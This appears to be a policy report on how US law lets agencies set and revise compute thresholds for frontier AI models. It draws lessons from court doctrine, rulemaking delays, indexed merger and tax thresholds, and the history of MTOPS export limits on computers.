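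The doctrine could still become stricter. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. He dissented again in the 2025 case, joined by two other justices. Under his approach, a tenfold cut to a threshold would be hard to call a detail unless the law named the ability that the threshold should track. For now, according to Notice & Comment, the Court probably sees less need to tighten the doctrine because it restrains agencies in two other ways. It no longer defers to their readings of the law, and it demands clear authority for very large claims of power.

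### Who decides what the law means?

Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a horsepower threshold. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the definition because it found the law ambiguous and the Department's reading reasonable.

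The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) abolished this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. If the motor case came up today, a court would be more likely to compare the two definitions and choose the better one.

Congress can still let an agency define a term in a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly allowed for this, and cited a law that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard" by regulation. In such cases a court checks that the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons, but it does not choose the definition itself. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the statute.

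The Commerce Department's power to change the number is just as explicit. Judges would still decide how far "technological developments" extends. No court has ruled on a clause like this, so the last column of the table is a prediction:

| What the Department does | Its reason | Within its power? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the threshold to 10^25 | Better algorithms have made the same ability cheaper | Very likely |
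| Raises it to 10^27 | New software protects hospitals and banks from AI-assisted attacks | Probably |
| Raises it to 10^27 | Small companies cannot afford to comply | Probably not |
| Adds the compute a model uses to answer questions | Models now reason for longer before answering | Doubtful, because this changes the measure |
| Replaces the number with a test of hacking ability | Small models have become dangerous | Probably not |

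The last two rows show how a narrow clause can limit an agency. *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency allowed to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to respond to a breakthrough by using a measure other than training compute. A law that gives no explicit power to update the threshold is riskier still. Such a law might simply cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, as an early draft of California's SB 1047 did. If an agency then announced that this meant 10^25 FLOP, a developer could ask the court to work out the figure independently.

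### When is the change too big?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs especially clear authority for some actions. The Supreme Court has rejected an agency's claim of power when it concerns an issue of vast economic and political significance and Congress has not clearly given the agency that power (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2022). To push the whole country from coal toward other sources of electricity, the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants.

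Cutting the threshold to 10^25 looks small by comparison. It would cover about 53 more models at the end of 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. One of the Court's earlier cases, about a ban on evictions, involved nearly $50 billion. Compliance would have to cost more than $900 million per model to reach that sum, which is over ten times Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a 10^26 run.

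However, a rule that let officials stop the release of leading models would be significant even if its paperwork cost little. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly count as a major question in some regulatory settings. Even then, the Department could point to statutory text that specifically lets it change the threshold. Its legal position would be weaker if it used an old clause for a new purpose. *Legal Considerations* describes a scenario in which an agency runs a licensing system with a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to catch a new kind of cheap but powerful model. A skeptical court might say that Congress never clearly approved the expanded system.

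The tariff case of February 2026 makes the doctrine's future harder to predict. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to tax them. Only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) takes this as a sign that the doctrine has become more tenuous. But *West Virginia* still binds lower courts, and a developer would certainly cite it.

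Part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in the tariff case is useful to anyone drafting a threshold law, although only two other justices joined that part. He contrasted the emergency law with statutes in which Congress had clearly delegated tariff powers. One caps the tariff at 15% and limits it to 150 days, and others require an investigation and public hearings first. He also gave weight to the fact that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century. An agency that adjusted its threshold every year or two from the start would be less open to that objection than one that waited a decade to make its first change. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies, so an alarming AI incident would not by itself make up for vague wording in the statute.

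### Seventeen months to change one number

To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. Rules with large economic effects also go to a White House office for review, usually both as a proposal and in final form, which typically adds several months.

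A fairly fast schedule for lowering a threshold might allow three months for drafting, three for the first White House review, two for comments, four for answering them, three for the second review and two before the rule takes effect, for a total of 17 months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls 4.4-fold in that time. A threshold of 10^25 that was right when drafting began should then be about 2.3 × 10^24 when the rule takes effect. After three years of rulemaking, the original threshold would be almost 23 times too high.

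The Department could set the threshold to suit the conditions expected when the rule takes effect, instead of those when its evidence was gathered, but it would then have to defend a forecast. The Department would also be wise to propose a range of possible thresholds, because courts can strike down a final rule that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

An agency may skip these steps for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception in October 2023 to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. Courts tend to read the exception narrowly. An agency would have a strong reason to use it if someone discovered that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can help novices make a biological weapon. The general improvement of algorithms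 would be a weak reason, because the agency could have foreseen it and started earlier.

Congress can also make the process faster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress expressly allow interim or direct final rules, which let an agency publish a rule first and take comments afterward. With two months of drafting and no White House review, the same cut could take effect in perhaps three months. In that time, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by less than a quarter.

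### The reasons have to hold up

In a 1983 case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had concluded that drivers would detach the automatic belts, but they had not explained why they did not require airbags instead. Under the ruling, an agency must look at the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives and explain how the facts support its choice.

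The developer in the example has its best chance here. An eight-month halving time supports a threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, close to what the Department chose. But at the rate of 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in small experiments, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^25, and the developer's model would be exempt. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would be 10^24. The Department has to explain why it relied on one estimate and gave the others less weight, and why a smaller cut or an exemption for particular developers would not be enough, though it does not have to prove which estimate is right. Relying on confidential company data would make this harder, since outsiders could not comment on evidence they had not seen.

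If the Department lost, the court would probably cancel the new rule, the number would go back to 10^26, and the Department would have to start again. A temporary order blocking the rule during the lawsuit could also restore the old number for months.

Congress can also cancel a new regulation under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 by passing a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president has to sign the resolution, so it rarely succeeds against a rule that the same president's officials have just made. Rules are most at risk after an election, when a new Congress and president can cancel those from the last months of the previous administration. Once a rule is canceled, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. If Congress canceled a threshold of 10^25, the Department could not be sure that 2 × 10^25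 was different enough.

The Act also delays the start of "major" rules by 60 days. A rule can qualify as major if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million. A rule that newly covered 53 models would reach that amount if compliance cost just under $2 million per model.

### Export controls leave more freedom

The Bureau of Industry and Security can move much faster when it regulates exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements and from the usual form of court review. A company could still argue that the Bureau had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but a challenge like State Farm's would be very difficult. If the threshold in the example applied only to exporting a model's weights, the Bureau could cut it to 10^25 and have the change take effect on the day of publication.

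This freedom has two drawbacks. A rule about exports cannot require an American developer to test a model that it uses and sells only in the United States. Officials can also undo such a rule as quickly as they made it. The Bureau gave up its framework for model weights within four months of publishing it. Developers who must plan a training run a year ahead get little certainty from a threshold set this way.

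### Would a formula avoid these problems?

The limits depend on who adopts the formula. If Congress writes into law that the threshold halves every eight months, it has made the policy decision, and the agency only does the arithmetic. A court would have no excessive delegation to find, and the major questions doctrine would not apply, because it concerns how courts interpret an agency's powers. The threshold would fall from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years without a rulemaking.

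A formula adopted by the Department is more open to legal challenge. The Department would have to put it through notice and comment once and defend it against the argument that a power to "change" a number does not include letting the number change by itself. After that, updates could be quick, as they are for the telephone fund. The Commission adopted a regulation that sets the companies' payments by dividing projected expenses by projected revenue. Each quarter it approves new projections, publishes the resulting rate (25.2% in the quarter that led to the lawsuit) and has 14 days to reconsider. The projections become available only one to two months before the quarter begins. If a threshold followed the same timetable, efficiency would improve by about 19% between the data and the new number, compared with more than fourfold under the 17-month schedule.

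The comparison holds only to the extent that the inputs are similar. Adding up companies' revenue takes little judgment, but estimating algorithmic progress requires choosing the tests, the baseline and how to treat distilled models, and each choice can change the result several-fold. If the regulation leaves these choices open, the Department makes new policy with every update, and a developer could fairly demand notice and comment each time. The formula therefore has to specify the method in advance and leave only the measurements to be filled in.

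### Borrowing someone else's number

If the Department wants to use an index from a research group such as Epoch AI, a separate rule applies, the private non-delegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the whole industry, calling this "delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later the Court upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

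The telephone fund fits the second pattern. A private nonprofit company estimates the programs' costs and adds up the revenue figures. The challengers complained that the Commission nearly always accepts these numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it does not matter how often an agency rejects a private body's figures, as long as they cannot take effect without the agency's approval. The Court also rejected the argument that a lawful delegation from Congress to the agency and a lawful delegation from the agency to a private body could be unlawful in combination.

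A law that said "the threshold shall fall at the rate most recently published by Epoch AI" would be at real risk of being struck down. The group could change its method and give a dozen companies new legal duties the same day, with no official responsible for the decision. The risk would be greater if the group took money from AI developers, because the Court objected in 1936 mainly to private parties governing their competitors. If the group instead sent its estimate to the Department, which could check it, alter it and publish the threshold under its own name, the arrangement would be much like the fund's. But the Department would have less control over the group than the Commission has over the nonprofit, whose board it appoints and whose budget it approves. The Department would need the group's data and code in any case to answer comments about them.

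Congress could also adopt a published estimate as it stood on a given date. That involves no delegation, because legislators know the number when they vote, but the number would become outdated like any other fixed threshold.

States follow their own constitutions here. A state legislature can nearly always copy another government's existing number, but adopting whatever number that government chooses in the future is riskier, and some state courts have treated it as giving away legislative power. California's courts are fairly tolerant. In 1968 the state's Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid, partly because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. By the same logic, California could probably tie its threshold to a federal one that Congress or an agency set for similar purposes. Linking it to a private index would be harder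 to defend, unless a state department approved each figure. New York's constitution adds another obstacle, a clause against applying existing law by mere reference, although the state's courts have read it narrowly.

### How to write a power that lasts

Most of these weaknesses come from the four words "to reflect technological developments". A more durable clause could look like this:

- **Aim.** The Department sets the threshold at the level "requisite" to cover new models at least as capable as the best model trained with 10^26 FLOP by the law's base date. The Supreme Court has read "requisite" to mean neither higher nor lower than necessary.
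- **Evidence.** The Department must consider published estimates of efficiency gains, test results and new defenses, and must publish the calculation.
- **Bounds.** The threshold stays between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP and moves by at most a factor of four a year.
- **Procedure.** Every year by a fixed date, the Department proposes a number or explains why it should not change. Comments last 30 days, and the final rule follows within 60 more.
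- **Sudden danger.** The Department may act first and take comments afterward, but the emergency number lapses after 150 days unless it completes the normal procedure.
- **Fallback.** If a court cancels a new number, the previous one applies.

The aim and the evidence matter most legally, and bounds alone would not be enough. In the telephone case, the justices imagined a law that let the Commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion, and observed that such a limit would leave it with boundless power. The bounds are more useful to developers, who could plan for a worst case. With the fourfold limit, the cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would take at least two annual steps.

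The fixed date makes the agency less likely to neglect the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of federal agencies that found they were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. The Commerce Department is also a safer choice than an independent commission, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the telephone case that giving such powers to agencies outside the president's control raises substantial constitutional questions.

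If Congress wants to let the Department add a capability test, it should grant that power in a separate clause with its own criteria. A single broad power to redefine "frontier model" would be more flexible, but it would invite both the non-delegation and the major questions arguments.

A clause like this would also slow a later administration trying to weaken the rule. State Farm concerned officials removing a safety requirement, and the Court held them to the same standard as officials who impose one. To move the threshold from 10^25 back to 10^26, the Department would have to show that models between the two thresholds no longer had the abilities named in the law, or that Congress's aim did not require covering them.

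## What do automatically adjusted thresholds in merger and tax law show?

In the United States, companies must report mergers above a certain value to the government before completing them. Formulas have adjusted that value since 2005 and income tax brackets since 1985. Congress left some other tax limits fixed for decades, so the effects of indexed and fixed limits can be compared.

### A merger threshold that grows with the economy

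Before 1976, companies could merge quickly and then fight the government in court for years. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made both companies in a large deal notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, before completing it.

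According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies reported 2,006 transactions that year. Officials demanded more information about 41 of them and took action against 18 deals, 16 of which companies had reported. Antitrust law also applies to smaller deals, but officials have to find those by other means.

The 1976 law set the basic threshold at $15 million, and Congress did not change it until 2001, when it rose to $50 million. Consumer prices had roughly tripled by then, so the new threshold was only a little higher than the original after inflation. *Gross National Product (GNP); Total, Transactions* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that GNP grew much more than prices, rising 5.4-fold between the third quarters of 1976 and 2000. A threshold that had kept pace with GNP would have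 reached about $82 million.

The same amendment required yearly adjustments from 2005. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the $50 million changes in proportion to gross national product (GNP), the value of what a country's residents produce, compared with the year ending September 30, 2003:

T = $50 million × GNP now ÷ GNP in the base year

For 2026, the inputs are $31,116 billion, the third-quarter 2025 figure in FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP)* (2025), and $11,621 billion for the third quarter of 2003, both at annual rates. The result is $133.88 million, which rounds up to the $133.9 million in the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). The notice gives only the result. Anyone can check it against public data, but they would have to work out which data to use, because averages for the full fiscal years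 give slightly more than $134 million.

The threshold rose 5.9% from $126.4 million the year before. The first two adjustments were similar in size, raising it to $53.1 million in 2005 and $56.7 million in 2006, according to Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments* (2006). Each adjustment is calculated from the original $50 million, so rounding errors don't build up.

The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new thresholds each January, and they take effect 30 days later. In the rule that set up this system, *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005), officials skipped public comment because they considered the changes technical. They estimated that a typical yearly adjustment would have exempted 45 of the 1,104 transactions reported in fiscal 2003, or about 4%.

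### What companies did once they no longer had to report

The jump in 2001 shows how companies respond when a higher threshold exempts their mergers from notification. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used it to study whether notification deters mergers between competitors or merely creates paperwork.

The study simultaneously compared the years before 2001 with those after, deals that no longer had to be reported with larger ones that still did, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. A recession or a stock market crash would probably have affected large deals as well as small ones, so a change that appeared only among small deals between competitors likely came from the new threshold. The sample contained more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Two companies counted as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code.

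Wollmann's 2018 *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* gives the yearly averages:

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of deals still above the threshold | 286 | 250 |
| All newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| All mergers still above the threshold | 1,536 | 1,271 |

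Both groups of mergers shrank after the boom of the late 1990s. But newly exempt mergers between competitors became more common than expected from the other groups. Wollmann estimated that the change led to 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, and that the companies bought in them had $53 billion of revenue over ten years. Excluding deals above $150 million lowered the estimate to 235 a year, and excluding software companies lowered it to 241. In both cases, small mergers between competitors were still a fifth to a quarter more common than they would have been without the change.

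So companies not only stopped filing forms but also made deals they would probably have avoided if officials had been watching. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* follows industries for two decades after the change. Its abstract also reports a shift toward deals within the same industry, though goods-producing and service industries responded differently.

Stapp accepts that the threshold changed merger activity but not that the extra mergers were harmful. Some companies may have wanted to avoid the cost of filing or the risk of a mistaken challenge. Four-digit industry codes are also much broader than the markets companies compete in. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. The government blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to show whether the new threshold let through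 deals the government would have stopped. Wollmann also says the study cannot be used to weigh the costs of the change against its benefits.

A later study, Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, comes closer to measuring harm. It covers about 4,000 changes in the ownership of kidney dialysis centers from 1996 to 2017, about half of which companies had to report. Exemption from reporting reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%. After exempt deals that left patients with much less choice, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%. Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million, not counting companies' own costs. The result may not hold elsewhere. For example, reported and unreported hospital mergers have had similar average effects on prices.

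A dialysis center may be worth only $3 million to $5 million, but if the buyer owns the only other center in town, patients have nowhere else to go. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives funeral homes as another example of a local business where small deals matter. The price of a deal is a rough guide to harm, and adjusting the threshold for economic growth doesn't make it a better one. Training compute is a similarly rough guide to what a model can do.

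Official statistics can hide this problem because they cover mainly the deals that companies report. The dialysis study found harmful deals far below the reporting threshold. Yet the fiscal 2025 figures, taken alone, seem to support raising it, because officials made no detailed request about any of the 61 deals worth $100 million to $150 million. An AI regulator that tests only models above its compute threshold could likewise raise the threshold without knowing about harm from models below it, so it should also test a sample of those models.

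Companies also respond to where the threshold is set. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes research on deals that cluster just below the threshold, and the cluster moves each year when the threshold is adjusted. The law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid reporting, but it is hard to prove why they agreed on a price. AI developers could just as easily plan training runs slightly below a compute threshold. Moving the threshold each year would not prevent this, although a threshold announced only shortly before training would be harder to stay just below.

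### Two tax limits that Congress left alone

Fixed tax brackets have a problem similar to that of a fixed compute threshold. Suppose people pay 10% on their first $20,000 of income and 20% on the rest. Someone who earns $30,000 pays $4,000, or 13.3%. If prices and wages double, the same person earns $60,000, which buys only what $30,000 did before, but pays $10,000, or 16.7%. Economists call this bracket creep. Indexing the brackets to prices raises the first one to $40,000, so the tax is $8,000 and the rate returns to 13.3%.

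Consumer prices rose 13.5% in 1980, which made bracket creep hard for voters to ignore. The following year Congress passed a law tying federal tax brackets to the consumer price index from 1985. Since then, a pay rise that only matches inflation has not pushed people into a higher bracket.

Congress did not index every limit in the tax code. In 1969, Treasury officials reported that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no income tax in 1966. Congress responded with a minimum tax, which later became the alternative minimum tax. Taxpayers calculate their tax under the ordinary rules and again under rules with fewer deductions and a large exemption, then pay the higher amount. The ordinary brackets rose with prices, but the exemption for married couples, which was $45,000 from 1993, did not, so inflation gradually made the tax under the alternative rules higher for more families.

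From 2001, Congress repeatedly passed temporary increases in the exemption. The last one expired at the end of 2011, and its replacement did not become law until January 2, 2013. For more than a year, tens of millions of people could not be sure which rules applied to their 2012 income. The new law finally indexed the exemption.

The limits for taxing Social Security benefits are still fixed. Under a 1983 law, single people owe income tax on part of their benefits if their income, as the law counts it, exceeds $25,000, and couples do if theirs exceeds $32,000. The $25,000 limit would have had to rise to about $75,000 by 2024 to keep its 1984 value. In 1993 Congress added a second pair of limits, above which more of the benefit is taxable, and did not index those either. A temporary deduction for people aged 65 and over, which began in 2025, reduces many retirees' tax but does not change the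 limits.

These approximate figures show how many people each tax reached:

| Tax | Year | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | 1970 | 20,000 returns | 0.03% of returns |
| Alternative minimum tax | 1990 | 130,000 returns | 0.1% |
| Alternative minimum tax | 2011 | 4.2 million returns | 3% |
| Alternative minimum tax, if Congress had not acted | 2012 | 30 million returns | 20% |
| Tax on Social Security benefits | 1984 | – | Under 10% of beneficiaries |
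| Tax on Social Security benefits | 2014 | 25.5 million people | 49% |

Besides inflation, the tax spread because incomes grew faster than prices and because tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 lowered ordinary tax bills, so the alternative tax exceeded the ordinary one for more people. A tax that began with 155 rich people came close to reaching a fifth of all taxpayers. If training budgets keep growing, a fixed compute threshold could similarly come to cover many developers its drafters never had in mind.

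The two taxes also show why legislators may leave a limit alone even when they know it is outdated. The tax on benefits helps pay for Social Security and Medicare, so raising the limits would cost those programs money. Similarly, a company or campaign group that benefits from an outdated compute threshold will have a reason to oppose changing it. Indexing avoids a new political fight each year, but only if legislators first agree on what the index should do.

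### Choosing an index is a policy decision

The merger threshold would be lower if Congress had indexed it to consumer prices instead of GNP. Consumer prices rose by about 75% between 2003 and 2025, which would have raised the $50 million threshold to about $88 million. Indexing to GNP, which also reflects growth in population and productivity, raised it to $133.9 million. Every deal between those two figures is exempt because Congress chose GNP.

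The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 notice uses both kinds of index. The deal sizes that separate one filing fee from the next follow GNP and have risen by about 17% since the base year of 2022. The fees themselves follow consumer prices, so the largest rose by about 9%, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million. Before Congress indexed the fees, they had gone more than a decade without an adjustment for inflation, according to an earlier Commission notice, although the Commission revised the thresholds every year. California's SB 53 could develop a similar mismatch, since its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If the legislature indexed only the compute threshold, inflation would slowly reduce the real value of the revenue limit.

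In 2017 Congress kept tax brackets tied to prices but switched to a different index, the chained consumer price index. It better reflects how people switch to cheaper goods, for example by buying chicken when beef becomes expensive, and it usually rises about a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year than the old index. If the old index rises 2.5% a year and the new one 2.25%, a bracket that starts at $100,000 today will start at about $210,000 after 30 years under the old index and $195,000 under the new one. The slower index therefore puts more income into higher brackets. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, expected the change to raise about $134 billion in its first ten years.

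Congress raised taxes by choosing the chained index, even though statisticians had good reasons to prefer it and the same official agency publishes both indices. In this example, the two indices would produce tax brackets that differ by less than 1% after three years. Over the same period, the two baselines in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would produce compute thresholds that differ more than fourfold. A legislature that told an agency to use "the best available estimate" of algorithmic progress would therefore leave the agency a far larger policy decision than Congress made in 2017.

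The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises values of the chained index for about a year after first publishing them. To keep brackets from changing after the fact, the tax law uses the latest values available on a set date each year. A compute threshold tied to an index of algorithmic progress would need a similar rule for revised estimates.

### Why compute is harder to index

The merger threshold has risen 2.7-fold since 2003. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an indexed compute threshold would fall about 2.8-fold in one year. Developers would have one year to adapt to a change of similar size to the one merging companies have adapted to over more than two decades. Export officials have also had to adjust thresholds based on computer speed, and the pace of change there is closer to that of AI compute.

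Delays also matter more when change is faster. When GNP grows about 6% a year, a threshold based on year-old GNP data is only slightly out of date, but a compute threshold based on year-old data could be almost three times too high. The number of covered models could also change much more than the 4% that the Commission expected for merger filings. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would more than triple the number of covered models, and indexing could lower the threshold that much in a little over two years.

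Prices and output are also much easier to measure than algorithmic progress, for which estimates differ by a factor of two or more and no official agency produces them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put inflation at 4.2% over the 12 months to May 2026. If the true figure were a percentage point lower and the same error recurred every year, an indexed tax bracket would be only about 3% too high after three years. By June 2026, the first published GNP figure for the third quarter of 2025 had been revised up by only about 0.02%, enough to move the merger threshold by about $30,000 before rounding.

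Even good official statistics can be late or missing. According to the US Inflation Calculator, the consumer price index has no figure for October 2025 because government funding had lapsed. The shutdown also delayed much of the data on national output, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis had to combine methods it normally uses for two separate estimates. It released its figures on December 23, just in time for the merger notice published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 16. A law with a compute index would need a backup for missing data, such as keeping the old threshold or applying a modest cut set in advance. Keeping the old threshold would do little harm in merger law, but after a year it could leave a compute threshold far too high.

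The strongest argument for indexing tax brackets is that it preserves a decision legislators have already made. If prices double, raising the start of a bracket from $20,000 to $40,000 keeps it at the same real income. Indexing a compute threshold to algorithmic progress would also preserve the legislature's decision if the aim was to cover a fixed level of ability, but not if it was to have regulators concentrate on the most advanced models.

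The merger threshold is a more useful comparison here because it rises with the whole economy, much as a frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training runs. This keeps the number of filings manageable, but it also exempts deals that would have been reportable if the threshold had risen only with inflation, and nobody has to check that they are harmless. Wollmann's evidence suggests that some are harmful. If small deals can do serious harm in local markets, there is a case for lowering the threshold or adding special rules for certain industries, but the formula keeps raising the threshold. Several states already require separate notice of healthcare mergers.

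Mistakes in tax thresholds are also easier to repair than mistakes in compute thresholds. When Congress raised the minimum tax exemption in January 2013, it applied the new figure to income from the year before, and people who had paid too much tax could get it back. Officials can challenge a harmful merger after it closes, though separating the companies is difficult. If a compute threshold is too high and a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, lowering the threshold the next year cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

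## What happened when export controls were tied to computer speed?

For decades, the United States has used a limit on computer speed to decide which computers need an export license. The aim is to keep countries such as China and Russia from using American computers to design nuclear weapons or do other military work. The limit kept becoming outdated as computers improved, and officials raised it nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

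In 1991 the Commerce Department began measuring computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *Export Controls* (2000), one of several reviews by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). MTOPS measure a machine's speed, while a training compute threshold counts total operations, but advances in technology can quickly make either kind of limit outdated. The executive branch could change the MTOPS limit by regulation without first asking for public comments, so the limit's history shows what happens when an agency is given the power to revise a threshold and uses it often.

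### From 195 to 190,000

Until 1996 the limit was much the same for most countries. Then officials sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies needed no license, and exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially banned. The limit mattered most for tier 3, which included about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel.

The table shows the general limit until 1996 and then the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers had a lower limit until 2000. The figures and reasons come from GAO's reviews, the Commerce Department's rules and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

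| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | Machines this fast would be on sale worldwide by 1997 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | Continuing progress in the industry |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
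| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3-fold | Rapid technological advances |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 32-processor machines of about 190,000 MTOPS expected in early 2002 |

From 1994 to 2002, the limit grew each year by a factor of about

(190,000 ÷ 1,500)^(1/8) ≈ 1.8

The export-control speed threshold doubled every 14 months (about 1.8-fold a year), or rose 2.4-fold a year if the jump in 1994 is included. Training compute for frontier AI models has grown about fivefold a year, so to keep pace, AI regulators would have to raise their thresholds faster than export officials did.

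The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then increased 27-fold in 31 months. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review it every six months.

Officials usually argued that they could no longer control machines sold everywhere. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), for example, the Commerce Department raised the limit for military buyers from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS because slower machines had become too common to control. This reason differs from the two discussed earlier for AI, because the limit followed the mass market rather than a fixed military ability or the world's fastest computers.

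That reason makes sense for an export ban, which achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Framework exempted models weaker than the best open model for a similar reason. But availability elsewhere is a poor reason to end a duty to test AI models, because testing can still reveal a danger when many companies sell similar models.

Even when a limit follows the market, officials must choose which computer to base it on. In 2000, they expected a new four-processor computer to reach about 24,000 MTOPS, or 6,000 per processor. The 2002 limit was based on servers that also had about 6,000 MTOPS per processor, but each had 32 processors. Much of the increase in the limit between those years therefore came from choosing a bigger computer as the reference rather than from faster chips.

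### Congress makes the President wait

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that after the 1996 increase, companies exported powerful computers without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license.

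The President could raise this notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover how easily other countries could supply such computers, every military use for them, and how those uses would affect national security. *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, from the Wisconsin Project, the arms control group that had first proposed stricter rules, calls the act the first reversal of its kind in recent history. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that rapid progress would soon make the provision look absurd.

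He was largely right about the number. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS would have required a notice for ordinary office machines.

If the appropriate limit rose at the actual limit's average growth rate, it would increase by about 35% during a 180-day wait. Chips could improve faster than that over short periods. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that fall.

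The wait applied to changes in the notification level, but the President could raise the license limit for civilian buyers at once. As a result, in August 1999 a civilian buyer in China could receive a 12,000 MTOPS computer without a license, but until January 2000 the exporter still had to give notice of any machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

The delays also overlapped with the six-monthly reviews. A notification level of 12,500 took effect on August 14, 2000, eleven days after Clinton announced the next round of changes. Its replacement, 28,000, took effect on February 26, 2001, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) had scheduled, and lasted 22 days. Congress had by then cut the waiting period to 60 days, so the next increase, to 85,000, could take effect on March 20.

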